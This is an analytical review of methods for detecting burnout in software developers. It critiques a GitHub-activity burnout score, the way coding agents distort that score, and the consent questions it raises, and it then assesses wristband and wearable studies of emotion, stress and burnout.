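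The team doesn't rely on questionnaires, for two reasons. Disengagement is half of what the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI) measures, so the people furthest into burnout are the least likely to answer it. A questionnaire also covers only the present, so researchers can't use one to find out whether a maintainer who left in 2019 was burned out at the time. The paper went to JAWs, a workshop at the software engineering conference ASE 2026 that asks for early-stage ideas and leaves the full version to a journal, so the results are best treated as a pilot.

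### The fourteen signals

BurnRiSc has seven signals for each of the OLBI's two dimensions.

| Dimension | Signal | Change that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Off-hours activity | A larger share of activity outside the person's usual ten-hour window |
| Exhaustion | Arousal | Calmer words, according to a word list |
| Exhaustion | Merge time | More days between opening a pull request and merging it |
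| Exhaustion | Fatigue language | Sentences closer to phrases such as "running on empty" |
| Exhaustion | Flat sentiment | Text closer to neutral |
| Exhaustion | Lexical diversity | A less varied vocabulary |
| Exhaustion | Novel words | Fewer words that the person has not just used |
| Disengagement | Commit volume | Fewer commits |
| Disengagement | Review participation | Fewer reviews |
| Disengagement | Rejected pull requests | A larger share closed without merging |
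| Disengagement | Abandoned pull requests | A larger share never closed |
| Disengagement | Pronouns | More "I" relative to "we" |
| Disengagement | Detachment language | Sentences closer to phrases such as "you decide" |
| Disengagement | Negative sentiment | More negative text |

To detect language that expresses fatigue or detachment, Sanko and colleagues wrote 30 example phrases for each. A language model turns each phrase and each sentence of a message into a list of numbers, and the program measures how close each sentence is to its three nearest phrases. To check the scores, the team read 90 scored messages and judged about 68% of the high-scoring ones to be correct matches. Sarcasm was the main cause of false matches.

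Some of the signals are questionable. Merge time and rejections depend on the pull request's reviewer as well as its author. Sentiment is counted in two ways that can conflict. An angry comment raises the disengagement score because it is negative, but lowers the exhaustion score because it is not emotionally flat. Sanko and colleagues accept that no single signal indicates burnout, and rely on the combination.

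### One contributor in one month

The program compares people only with their own past, because some contributors produce many times more than others. This requires a long record, so the team left out anyone with less than three years of history. Someone who was exhausted from the start therefore has no better period for comparison.

Suppose Ana has maintained a library for five years. In March, 38% of her activity falls outside her usual hours, a higher share than in 54 of her 60 earlier months, so the level component of this signal is 54/60, or 0.90. The program also fits a straight line to her off-hours share over the last four months and ranks its slope against those of earlier four-month stretches. The share rose faster than in 80% of them, so the trend component is 0.80, and the mean of the two components is 0.85.

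Next comes smoothing, with a four-month moving average in which recent months count more. Under a common convention, the new month counts for 40% and the running average for 60%. If Ana's running average was 0.65, the new value *x* is 0.73. The program then puts *x* through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that pushes middling values apart:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8(x - 0.65)}}$$

The curve converts Ana's 0.73 to a risk score of 0.65, and an ordinary month, with *x* at 0.5, to 0.23. Sanko and colleagues moved the centre of the curve from 0.5 to 0.65 so that a person who behaved exactly as usual would not get a middling risk score.

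The other 13 signals go through the same steps, after the program has reversed those for which a fall is the warning sign. Ana made fewer commits than in most months, and her score for commit volume is 0.52. The program then takes a weighted average within each dimension, with weights that add up to one:

$$E = \sum_i w_i^E s_i, \qquad D = \sum_j w_j^D s_j, \qquad \text{risk score} = \frac{E + D}{2}$$

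The table gives Ana's scores with the weights before this rescaling. The largest and smallest weights are close to the ones the team found, and the others are invented.

| Signals | Weight | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Exhaustion:* off-hours activity | 2.7 | 0.65 |
| Fatigue language | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Five others | 0.6 each | 0.25 on average |
| *Disengagement:* commit volume | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| Reviews and rejected pull requests | 0.1 each | 0.30 on average |
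| Four others | 0.6 each | 0.35 on average |

These give Ana an *E* of 0.42, a *D* of 0.43 and a risk score of 0.43, just above the threshold of 0.412. The threshold is not hard to cross, since an *x* of 0.61 on all 14 signals would be enough.

The program flags Ana only if her score stays above the threshold in March, April and May. It dates the flag to March, but anyone running the program live would learn of it only at the end of May.

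Ana may be burning out, or she may have started a demanding day job that leaves her less time to work on the library and pushes more of that work into late evenings. In either case, the two most heavily weighted signals, off-hours activity and commit volume, would raise her risk score.

### Fitting fourteen weights to ten cases

To find the weights, Sanko and colleagues took ten projects in which someone had publicly disclosed burnout, and from each the ten accounts with the most commits. Of these 100 accounts, 68 belonged to humans and had enough history. Ten of the 68 had disclosed burnout, which the team found by searching GitHub for words such as "burnout" and "leaving" and reading the results. Another twelve had a collapse in activity, defined as at least two consecutive months at or below half of their past monthly peak. The remaining 46 served as the comparison group.

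Ten cases are too few to fit fourteen weights, as Sanko and colleagues acknowledge, and they added the collapse group to help. They wanted weights that would put the comparison group lowest, the collapse group in the middle and the disclosed cases highest. For each set of weights, they took every person's highest monthly score ever and compared the medians of the groups. With *C* for comparison, *R* for collapse and *B* for disclosed burnout, the quantity they maximised is:

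$$M = (\text{med}\,B - \text{med}\,R) + (\text{med}\,R - \text{med}\,C) = \text{med}\,B - \text{med}\,C$$

The median of the collapse group cancels out of the formula. If the team actually used this formula, the twelve extra people had no influence on the weights, which depend only on the ten disclosed cases and the comparison group. The median of ten people is also just the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest values.

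To stop the weights from following the ten cases too closely, the team added a penalty for moving away from a preset anchor, and tried four anchors. With equal weights and no fitting, the difference between the medians was 0.121. Fitting raised it to between 0.187 and 0.243, depending on the anchor, and the team kept the weights from the best result. Averaged across the anchors, the highest weights were 2.67 for off-hours activity, 2.42 for commit volume and 1.32 for fatigue language, while reviews and rejected pull requests had about 0.09 each. Going by these averages, off-hours activity makes up at least a quarter of the exhaustion score, and commit volume at least 30% of the disengagement score.

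The way the team formed the groups may explain part of the weight on commit volume. The comparison group contains nobody with a qualifying collapse in activity, so its members will have steadier output than a random set of contributors. A signal based on falling output will therefore separate them from almost any other group, whether or not that group is burned out.

Sanko and colleagues also refitted the weights on 100 random resamples of the contributors. The separation hardly changed (mean 0.215, standard deviation 0.008), which they take as a sign that the fit does not depend on the particular people sampled. But each refit chose the weights that best separated the people in that resample, and fourteen adjustable weights are likely to produce some separation every time.

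### How early the flags came

In six of the ten disclosed cases, a flag preceded the disclosure by 6 to 15 months. These lead times are counted from the first of the flag's three months, so a live system would have given 4 to 13 months' notice. That would still be useful if burnout, and not something else, caused the flag.

The dates Sanko and colleagues publish for each case leave some doubt about whether the flags indicate burnout. The ten people received 17 flags in total, including four for one person over nine years. Only seven of the 17 fell in the two years before the flagged person's disclosure. The other ten may reflect earlier or later episodes that nobody disclosed, or they may be noise.

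Sanko and colleagues reach eight of ten by also counting a person's lifetime peak if it was above the threshold and fell within the two years before disclosure. This adds two people whose scores rose too briefly for a flag. But a lifetime peak can be identified only in hindsight, because a live program can't determine whether the score will later go higher. The live equivalent is an alarm for any single month above the threshold, and the team requires three months for a flag because single months are noisy.

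Lifetime peaks did not reliably occur near the disclosure either. Four of the ten fell outside the two-year window, at 33 and 61 months before the disclosure and 17 and 40 months after it. This also matters for the weights, because the team fitted them to lifetime peaks on the grounds that these come close to the disclosure. The paper's broadest count, ten of ten "over any prior time frame", includes flags that came 40 and 52 months before the disclosure, which can hardly be about the same episode.

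Of the 46 comparison contributors, 11 (24%) crossed the threshold at some point. The team calls this acceptable because open-source work is irregular and some of the 11 may have had burnout without disclosing it. However, the figure follows largely from how the team set the threshold, which is the midpoint between the comparison group's 75th percentile and the collapse group's 25th percentile. If the comparison group's percentile is the lower of the two, at most about a quarter of that group can be above the midpoint, and at least about three quarters of the collapse group must be. The results were 11 of 46 in the comparison group and 10 of 12 in the collapse group. To estimate error rates, the team would have to apply the threshold to people whose data wasn't used to set it.

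The best evidence for BurnRiSc is the held-out test, in which seven of the ten people who disclosed burnout scored above the comparison group's 80th percentile. If the score were unrelated to disclosure, only two would be expected to score that high, and seven or more would do so about once in a thousand tries. So the people who disclosed burnout probably left different traces from the others. But with only ten people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the test again uses lifetime peaks, two of which came after the disclosure. It is therefore stronger evidence that the groups differ than that anyone could have seen the difference in time.

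Sanko and colleagues checked whether the score simply picks out the busiest people. A person's peak score had a correlation of only 0.26 with a separate measure of how much and how regularly they contributed, which is fairly good evidence that it doesn't. The score may still mainly detect a drop in output. Comparing BurnRiSc with a rule based only on commits and hours would help test this, because if the simple rule did as well, the twelve other signals would be adding nothing.

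Sanko and colleagues acknowledge that people who announce their burnout may differ from those who leave silently, and that their search missed anyone who disclosed it elsewhere or in another language. All 68 developers were long-standing core contributors. Nobody in the study filled in the OLBI, so it is not known whether the risk score is related to the questionnaire it is supposed to approximate. The team names this comparison as a next step, and it would be more useful than tuning the weights further.

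### How many flags would be right

Sanko and colleagues report that 27 contributors had a peak above the threshold and that 16 of them had either disclosed burnout or had a severe collapse in activity. The other 11 match the comparison contributors above, but the 16 does not fit the rest of the paper. When the team counted peaks, it found eight of the disclosed cases and ten of the collapse cases, which makes 18 true cases and, with the other 11, 29 people. The two remaining disclosed cases had flags years earlier, so their lifetime peaks must also have been above the threshold, which brings the total to at least 31. The share of true cases is 59% by the paper's figure, 62% with 18 of 29, and 65% with 20 of 31. The paper's figure is the lowest of the three, so the discrepancy does not make the system look better, but it does suggest that the counts need checking.

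A larger problem is what counts as a true case. Only ten of the 31 had disclosed burnout. The team calls 16 of 27 a lower bound on precision, because some of the other 11 may have had undisclosed burnout. That holds only if everyone in the collapse group was burned out, and the team says it does not treat them as burnout cases. Like employees who resign, contributors often stop for other reasons. Falling commit volume also both raises the score and helps to define a collapse, so finding these people shows little about whether the score detects burnout.

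Precision also depends on how common burnout is among the people the system scores. Suppose a foundation runs a detector on 200 maintainers, and it flags 70% of those with burnout and wrongly flags 20% of the others, roughly as in the held-out test.

| | If 10% have burnout | If 30% have burnout |
|---|---|---|
| People with burnout | 20 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 14 | 42 |
| People without burnout | 180 | 140 |
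| Wrongly flagged | 36 | 28 |
| All flags | 50 | 70 |
| Precision | 28% | 60% |

A flag is probably wrong in the first column and probably right in the second, even though the detector is equally good in both. Both burnout rates are plausible, since Garcia Colato and colleagues found rates of 14% and 29% using different cutoffs, and there is no firm figure for open-source maintainers. The flags still provide some information in the first column, where 14 of the 50 people flagged have burnout, compared with only five in a random group of 50.

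Sanko and colleagues reply that BurnRiSc is for screening and that a diagnosis requires the OLBI itself or a clinician. They deliberately accept more false alarms to miss fewer people, because they think a short, friendly check-in with someone who turns out to be fine is better than leaving burnout undetected.

This is convincing if only the contributor sees the flag, but the paper should be clearer about that. It recommends that a flag prompt contributors to reflect on how they feel, and warns against using it to start an evaluation by someone else. It also suggests that projects could monitor burnout risk across all their contributors, which would mean someone at the project saw the flags. In the first column of the table, 36 healthy people would then be listed as likely burnout cases, and contributors worried about their standing might start hiding the signals. Sending the OLBI's 16 questions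 to all 200 would also take little effort, although the most disengaged might not reply.

### What coding agents do to the signals

Nine of the ten disclosures date from May 2023 or earlier, before coding agents, which can turn a task description into a finished pull request largely on their own. By February 2026, between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects showed traces of these agents, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026). In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined, the share of commits attributed to AI, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

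BurnRiSc excludes accounts that carry GitHub's "bot" tag, but as *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) points out, this misses code that an agent wrote and a person submitted under their own name. Removing those commits afterwards is difficult. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, masked the signatures that agents often leave, and trained detectors to recognise the agents' work. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859. But because agents had written only 5.9% of the test commits, its precision was 0.332, meaning that about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were from the human group. That group may include unsigned agent work, because the signatures are optional.

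Agents distort commit volume more obviously than any other signal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average monthly commits per developer rose from 79 to 150, while active days rose only from 14 to 15. The share of activity outside usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that such figures exaggerate any change in working time, because each additional commit leaves another timestamp.

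These changes would push BurnRiSc's two most heavily weighted signals in opposite directions, and ranking people against their own past makes the effect worse. Suppose Ana starts using an agent and her commits double. Every month now ranks at the top of her history, so the level component of commit volume shows almost no risk. If she then loses interest and her output falls by a third, it is still higher than in any month before the agent. The trend component would register the fall for a few months and then return to normal. Meanwhile, her off-hours share might rise by only four percentage points, but if it had never been that high before, the program would score each new month as extreme, because a percentile doesn't reflect the size of a change.

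The effect on hours may be smaller elsewhere. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits with AI-generated code fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of matched human commits. The number of commits can also fall when people use agents. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, much of the extra work that agents made possible helped engineers understand unfamiliar code but left no commit. Of the technical staff who used agents, 31% reported a higher mental load because of them and 51% a lower one. The actual effect on strain therefore seems to differ from person to person, and no fixed correction to the score could account for that.

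Text has a similar problem. In the projects that Horikawa and colleagues compared, the typical commit message by the agent Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human's. A contributor who switches to such messages will seem to have changed vocabulary, pronouns and tone overnight. Politeness may also distort the scores. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) rated 99.8% of review bots' comments as civil. If people let an assistant write their replies in the same even tone, negative sentiment will fall, and so will the disengagement score. The exhaustion score may rise, because BurnRiSc counts flat text as a sign of fatigue.

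Perhaps more often, people write a comment themselves and ask a model to polish it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects clues about the writer. The researchers had three language models rewrite texts by people who had completed psychological questionnaires, then ran classifiers trained to predict the writers' traits. For personality, the average F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Guessing would give 0.514, so rewriting removed more than a third of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. After rewriting, negative words were still associated with neuroticism, but no longer with low extraversion or agreeableness. The study used older models and did not include burnout, though BurnRiSc also uses emotion words and pronouns as signals.

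Sanko and colleagues raise most of these concerns. They note that a contributor who is disengaging can keep up commit volume by using an agent. They also note that help with writing might hide exhaustion or be a sign of it, since tired people have more reason to delegate. They plan to study both issues. For now, the fitted weights describe how people behaved on GitHub mostly before 2024.

### Consent when the data are public

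The 68 contributors published their work on GitHub so that others could use the code. Sanko and colleagues used that work to estimate the contributors' mental state. They list needing no contact with anyone as one of the method's advantages. They also say that the method raises questions of consent, which they plan to address in later work.

A monthly burnout estimate for an individual hardly seems non-personal, even if every commit behind it is public. This weakens the defence that anyone may look at public records, because GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* allow researchers to use "public, non-personal information" if they publish with open access. People also decide what to reveal by what a reader could reasonably learn from it. Someone who commits at two in the morning knows the time is visible but is unlikely to expect a program to rank it against five years of other nights.

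Asking every contributor for consent is often unrealistic. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025), a guide to research with this kind of data, notes that many contributors to a large project will have left or lost interest. It also says that researchers may rank contributors, but that publishing who ranked best or worst would be unethical. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) asks whether a few members can consent for a whole community, and warns that people who fear being traced may stop contributing to open source. A burnout score meant to keep maintainers from leaving could therefore drive some contributors away.

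Sanko and colleagues withhold names and identify projects only by number. But the paper gives the month of each disclosure and the search terms used to find them, and the disclosures are public posts by leading contributors, so a determined reader might find some of them. The team has also released its code, so others can compute scores for anyone with a long enough public record.

*Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) describes a more cautious approach that its researchers found workable. To measure the health of open-source projects, the largest of which had more than 1,200 contributors, they obtained consent from a project leader, put a prominent notice in the project, and shared results only for whole projects. Not every participant liked having to post the notice. A burnout score could also be averaged over a project, but with only two or three maintainers,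 the average would reveal nearly as much as the individual scores.

People may object to such a system if they discover it after its launch, even when it uses only public data, as the charity Samaritans found in 2014. It had released Radar, an app that flagged public tweets suggesting that the writer was in distress, so that friends could offer support. Critics objected that Samaritans had not notified the people being monitored or asked for their consent, that users would start censoring their tweets, and that bullies could use the alerts as easily as friends. Some people mocked the app's false alarms, according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. The charity suspended the app, apologised and deleted the data.

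Contributors could instead run BurnRiSc on their own history and keep the result to themselves. This would solve most of the consent problem and fits the team's advice that a flag should make a person stop and think. But it would have the same problem as questionnaires, because someone who has stopped caring about a project is unlikely to install the program.

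## Wristbands on developers: recognising emotion from skin and heart signals

Coding agents can change how many commits a developer makes and how the messages read, but they don't directly change the developer's pulse or sweat. Body sensors may also pick up reactions that people keep out of their writing. Researchers have been putting these sensors on programmers for more than a decade. In a blog post about this work, Müller and Fritz (2016) hoped it would allow immediate support, such as preventing interruptions while a developer is making good progress. Most studies since then have tried to recognise emotions, and the direct tests on burnout come from health care.

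### From sweat and pulse to numbers

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises when sweat glands become more active. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls these glands. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, a survey and benchmark, Liu and Ning (2026) give the usual level as 2 to 20 microsiemens. A single response takes one to three seconds to rise and another two to ten seconds to fall halfway back.

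Software splits the signal into tonic and phasic parts. The tonic part is the slowly drifting level, which also depends on the person and the surroundings. The phasic part is the short peaks, which are a more direct sign that something has just roused the wearer.

A wristband tracks the heart by shining light into the skin and measuring how blood volume changes with each beat. This gives the pulse and can also give heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall under stress. However, HRV readings are unreliable when the wearer moves, and typing is enough to disturb them, so the main studies of developers leave HRV out.

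Some people have much sweatier skin than others, so the raw numbers need adjusting. One common method subtracts the person's average and divides by their range:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - \text{mean}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

If a developer's conductance averages 5 microsiemens over two weeks and ranges from 2 to 12, a reading of 7 becomes (7 − 5) / 10, or 0.2. The program then takes a short stretch of signal, often the ten seconds before the developer reports an emotion, and computes features such as the average tonic level, the total height of the phasic peaks, and the difference between the current pulse and the usual one.

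Skin and heart signals should reveal arousal (how strong an emotion is) more easily than valence (how pleasant it is). People sweat more as an emotion gets stronger, whether it is pleasant or not, and their hearts can pound from excitement about a product launch or from dread of it. Mental effort also makes people sweat, so a developer absorbed in a difficult but enjoyable problem may produce much the same signals as one who is upset.

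### The laboratory results that raised expectations

Müller and Fritz published the best-known early result in 2015. They observed six professional developers and 11 doctoral students during two half-hour programming tasks, interrupting them every five minutes to ask how they felt. A classifier using brain waves, skin conductance, pulse and eye tracking distinguished positive from negative emotions with 71% accuracy.

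Few developers would wear all that equipment at their desks. In *Recognizing Developers' Emotions while Programming*, Girardi, Fucci and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for the smallest set of sensors that could recognise emotions. They had 23 computer science students do one of the same tasks while wearing an Empatica E4 wristband and a headset that measures brain waves. Each student rated their valence and arousal six times in half an hour. The task was hard, and only four students finished it. In 63% of the answers about progress, students said they were stuck.

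Using the wristband alone, the team's classifier had an accuracy of 0.71 for valence and 0.65 for arousal. Girardi and colleagues concluded that a wristband can reliably recognise developers' emotions. But 68% of the valence ratings were negative, so always answering "negative" would have scored 0.68. For arousal, always answering "high" would have scored 0.62. The classifier beat both of these scores by three percentage points, which is less than half a rating in a test set of about 14.

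The team points out that the classifier had much higher precision and recall, averaged over both classes, than these trivial programs. That is a fair defence, but it is weaker for people whose data the model had not seen. For them, the wristband was exactly as accurate as the trivial programs, and its average F1 for valence was 0.50, compared with 0.41 for always answering "negative" and 0.64 for the headset alone. Dropping the headset is therefore justified only when the model has already seen data from the same people.

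Arousal was no easier to recognise than valence, although the physiology suggests it should be. This may be partly because the labels came from the students' own ratings, and people seem to find arousal hard to rate. The team excluded one student who gave the same high score at every interruption, although his comments did not match it. Valence was also recognised more accurately than arousal in a study by Vrzakova and colleagues of 37 professional developers reviewing code. They combined skin conductance with eye tracking and reached 91% accuracy for valence and 84% for arousal. Gaze alone gave 86% and 77%, so most of the accuracy came from eye tracking.

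### Two or three weeks at five Dutch companies

For *Emotions and Perceived Productivity of Software Developers at the Workplace* (2022), Girardi, Lanubile and colleagues used the wristband in workplaces rather than in a laboratory. They recruited 21 professional developers, 18 of them men, from a startup, two medium-sized companies and two with more than 20,000 employees. The developers had an average of eight years of experience and took part for two or three weeks, depending on the length of their team's planning cycle.

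Each developer put on an Empatica E4 in the morning and wore it all day. About once an hour, a window popped up for them to rate their valence, arousal and dominance on five-point scales made of small drawings. They also reported their current activity, how productive they felt, and the reason for the emotion. Asking people repeatedly like this is called experience sampling, and it avoids relying on their memory of the day. Developers could postpone the questions or dismiss them for the whole day, but they still answered more than five times a day on average, which gave 1,255 reports.

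The developers felt fine most of the time, with average ratings of 4 out of 5 for valence and dominance and 3 for arousal. In the laboratory, by contrast, inexperienced students struggled with a task they mostly could not finish.

Girardi and colleagues sorted the reasons developers gave for 232 positive or negative ratings. The most common reasons for feeling good were being in flow, or absorbed in the work without distraction (37 mentions), taking breaks (34), getting code to work (15), solving a problem with colleagues (11) and finishing a task (11). The main reasons for feeling bad were failing to find the cause of a problem in the code (11), personal problems (11), fatigue (10), being stuck (8) and poor tools (8). Time pressure was mentioned only six times, but three of those mentions came with the lowest possible valence rating.

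The list suggests that an alarm would be hard to interpret. A perfect detector of bad moods would react the same way to a crashing computer, which needs replacing, and to trouble at home, which most people would not want their manager to hear about. Most of the work-related reasons are ordinary frustrations of programming. They could add up to exhaustion if they never let up, but the study was too short to show whether they do.

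Developers who felt better also felt more productive. Valence accounted for about 12% of the variation in perceived productivity, dominance for 4% and arousal for 3%. The link with valence was stronger in the afternoon (16%) than in the morning (6%), which the team suspects is because tired people find it harder to recover from a bad mood. The team does not claim to know whether mood affects productivity or the reverse. Developers also rated their mood and productivity in the same pop-up window, so those in a good mood may simply have given higher marks for everything.

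### What the classifier could tell

The team wanted to detect when a developer's mood was not positive, so that a tool could suggest a break or some help. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as positive and all others as non-positive. Two developers had no sensor data because the software did not run on their computers. Others forgot to switch the wristband on, or it lost contact with their skin without alerting them. That left 759 reports with usable signals, 58% of them positive.

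Girardi and colleagues tested their classifiers in two ways. In the first, they repeatedly set aside a random tenth of the reports for testing, so the same developers appeared in both the training and test data. In the second, they trained on 18 developers and tested on the nineteenth. The table gives the average results for the better version of each test.

| Test | Accuracy | Non-positive moments found | Non-positive flags that were right |
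|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the reports | 0.58 | 45% | 48% |
| Developer not in the training data | 0.50 | 40% | 45% |
| Always answering "positive" | 0.58 | 0% | no flags |

The paper lists an accuracy of 0.50 for always answering "positive", which makes the classifier look better than it was. Because 58% of the reports were positive, the correct figure is 0.58, the same as the classifier's average in the easier test. The classifier did learn a little, since its flags were right 48% of the time and random flags would be right 42% of the time. For new developers, this advantage shrinks to about three percentage points. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.68 for the best of ten random splits, but with about 76 reports in each test, one split in ten could easily do that well by luck.

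The paper's abstract states that the wristband can predict emotions "provided that training is performed on an individual basis", but the team did not train a separate model for any developer. They inferred the need for individual training from the gap between the two tests and from accuracies that ranged from 0.29 to 0.79 across the 19 developers. They attribute these differences to physiology, which is plausible. If one developer's pulse rises in a good discussion and another's rises in a bad one, a model trained on the first will make mistakes on the second. The gap is also large in an emotion dataset that Liu and Ning cite, where accuracy was 21.6 percentage points higher when the model had trained on the people it was tested on, with everything else unchanged.

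A less favourable explanation is that the model partly recognised people who were usually cheerful. Adjusting for each person's average and range makes this harder but does not rule it out. Training on a developer's first week and testing on the second would show whether individual models work, and comparing their predictions with simply guessing that developer's usual mood would show whether the sensor adds anything. But about 40 usable reports per person would provide very little training data. Calibrating a wristband this way could take weeks of hourly questions, and the answers would already give the developer a fairly good record of their moods without a classifier.

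Girardi and colleagues call the results promising but "not yet robust enough for practical usage". Given the correct baseline, even "promising" seems generous for the sensor results, though the experience sampling worked much better.

### Does the wristband respond to stress?

Low valence is not the same as stress, and most studies of programmers had measured only emotion. Martinez Montes, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure stress itself in *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress*. Ten students, nine of them doctoral candidates, solved two similar programming problems, with 20 minutes for the first and 15 for the second. The shorter limit was meant to make the second problem stressful.

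Neither the stress questionnaire nor the workload questionnaire showed a significant difference between the tasks. In interviews, some participants mentioned time pressure and others barely noticed it. Of the 15 features computed from skin and heart signals, only the number of phasic skin peaks per minute changed significantly, rising in the second task (p = 0.01).

The skin signal may have reflected stress that the participants did not report. This would matter for early warning, because Westerink and colleagues found that such peaks come before rises in the stress hormone cortisol. But testing 15 features gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one will reach p = 0.01 by luck. The number of peaks had also risen between the opening questionnaire and the first task, which makes luck less likely but suggests that the peaks may simply have increased during the session. Everybody did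 the shorter task second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of time spent wearing the device.

Martinez Montes and colleagues conclude that a shorter deadline is not enough to stress experienced programmers, and that ethics limit how much more stress a laboratory can impose. A student who fails an exercise still gets the restaurant voucher, and so has less at stake than an engineer whose change has taken down a payment system, a situation researchers can't create on purpose.

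### How well stress models carry over to new people

Far more data is available outside software development. Liu and Ning list 26 public EDA datasets relevant to stress, recorded during driving, exams, interviews, hospital shifts and ordinary days. The 22 EDA-only studies they reviewed used only nine of these datasets. Many used WESAD, a laboratory dataset with 15 people. Published accuracies on WESAD range from 66% for telling three states apart to 99% for two. The studies differ too much for their accuracies to be compared. In five of the studies, information from the test data leaked into the model, and one of those five reported 100% accuracy.

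To get comparable figures, Liu and Ning ran the same tests on five datasets covering 95 people, always testing on people the model had not seen. They cut the recordings into 30-second stretches and scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Unlike accuracy, it is high only if the model does well on both stressed and calm stretches. If half the stretches are stressed and the model is right equally often on both kinds, the MCC is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of correct answers, so an MCC of 0.44 means 72% correct.

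The table gives the results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It did best overall among the models compared when tested on people whose data was not used in training. Neural networks working directly on the signal did no better on average.

| Situation recorded | Trained on other people in the same dataset | Trained on the best-matching other dataset |
|---|---|---|
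| Laboratory session with stress, amusement and meditation (WESAD) | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Driving on real roads | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Physical, mental and emotional strain | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Simulated office work | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Memory task | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The dataset that most researchers use is by far the easiest. On simulated office work, the closest of the five to a developer's day, the MCC is 0.33, or about two thirds of predictions correct in the balanced case. The right-hand column is optimistic because it uses whichever other dataset matched best, which nobody would know in advance. When Liu and Ning trained the random forest on all four other datasets together, its MCC on WESAD fell from 0.74 to 0.20.

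A neural network trained on the other four datasets had an average MCC of 0.22. Further training on people from the target dataset, excluding the person being tested, raised this to 0.41, about as high as a network trained only on that dataset. So a company might not have to calibrate the model for each developer, but it would need labelled recordings from others doing similar work. However, the network reached 0.41 in experiments where the experimenter knew when each stressful task began, and real working days have no such schedule. This is one reason why studies of office workers often combine the pulse with typing and mouse movements.

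### Can a watch detect burnout?

A system that got many individual moments wrong might still detect burnout, because it could average its readings over months. Sleep and resting pulse may matter more for detecting burnout than sudden peaks in sweating. Two studies from 2026 compare wearable data with the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI), but their participants were clinicians and nurses, not developers.

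The better result comes from a children's hospital system in Kansas City. In *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*, Ayres, Quaye and colleagues (2026) gave Garmin watches to 62 clinicians for three months and asked them to complete the MBI every six weeks. The analysis included the 41 who wore the watch enough and answered enough questionnaires. The model separated those at higher risk from the others with an AUC of 0.88, correctly identifying 91% of the higher-risk group and 89% of the lower-risk group.

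The second percentage represents eight of nine people. Because there is no agreed cutoff, the team split each MBI dimension at the participants' median, and 32 of the 41 were in the higher-risk group. A median split should put about half on each side, so being on the worse side of one dimension was presumably enough to place someone in that group. "Burnout" here therefore means scoring worse than colleagues on at least one dimension, and some people would meet that definition even in a hospital where staff were doing well.

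The model may have learned where people worked, because all nine lower-risk clinicians worked in urgent care and all 17 from the hospital's inpatient department were in the higher-risk group. A rule that flagged everyone in the inpatient department and ignored the watch data would have an AUC of 0.77, counting ties as half. The highest and lowest heart rates and the pattern of distance walked were among the model's most useful features, and all of these could easily differ between an inpatient ward and an urgent care clinic.

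The number of features is an even bigger problem. The team computed 756 for each of the 41 clinicians and kept the 122 that differed between the groups at p < 0.10. If none of the 756 were related to burnout, about 76 would still pass a single test at that level by chance, and the team kept features that passed either of two tests. They apparently selected the features using all 41 people before dividing them for cross-validation. If so, the test participants' group labels had already influenced the selection, and this procedure can produce a high AUC even from random numbers. Ayres and colleagues had too few participants for a separate test set and warn that their results may overstate how well the model would work in other groups. The 0.88 will be hard to interpret until someone repeats the selection inside each training set or tests the model on new clinicians.

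*Objective Biobehavioral Measures Reflect Burnout States and Temporal Changes* (Bourassa, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2026) used a sounder test and got a more modest result. Fifty nurses in the southwestern United States wore an Oura ring, which measures sleep and pulse, for 30 days and completed the MBI at the start and end. Of the 45 with enough data, 14 were above the burnout threshold both times, 19 were below it both times, and 12 crossed it.

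The classifier had to tell the 14 nurses with burnout from the 19 without it, and the team always tested it on a nurse it had not trained on. With sleep data it classified 25 of the 33 correctly, or 76%, while labelling every nurse healthy would have been right for 58%. It found nine of the 14 nurses with burnout and wrongly flagged three of the others. (The sensitivity of 84% in the paper refers to the nurses without burnout.) It was right for 48% of the nurses with heart data alone and 45% with both kinds of data. In the Garmin study, heart rate was among the strongest signals, although the ring the nurses wore took its readings almost entirely at night.

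The most informative feature was how much a nurse's sleep varied from night to night, with a standard deviation of 1.6 hours in the burnout group and 1.1 hours in the other. But Bourassa and colleagues did not record who worked nights or rotating shifts. Changing shifts make sleep irregular and may also exhaust people, so the ring data may have reflected shift patterns, which the hospital already has on its rota. The test was also easier than real screening because it left out the 12 nurses who crossed the threshold, whom a hospital would also have to score.

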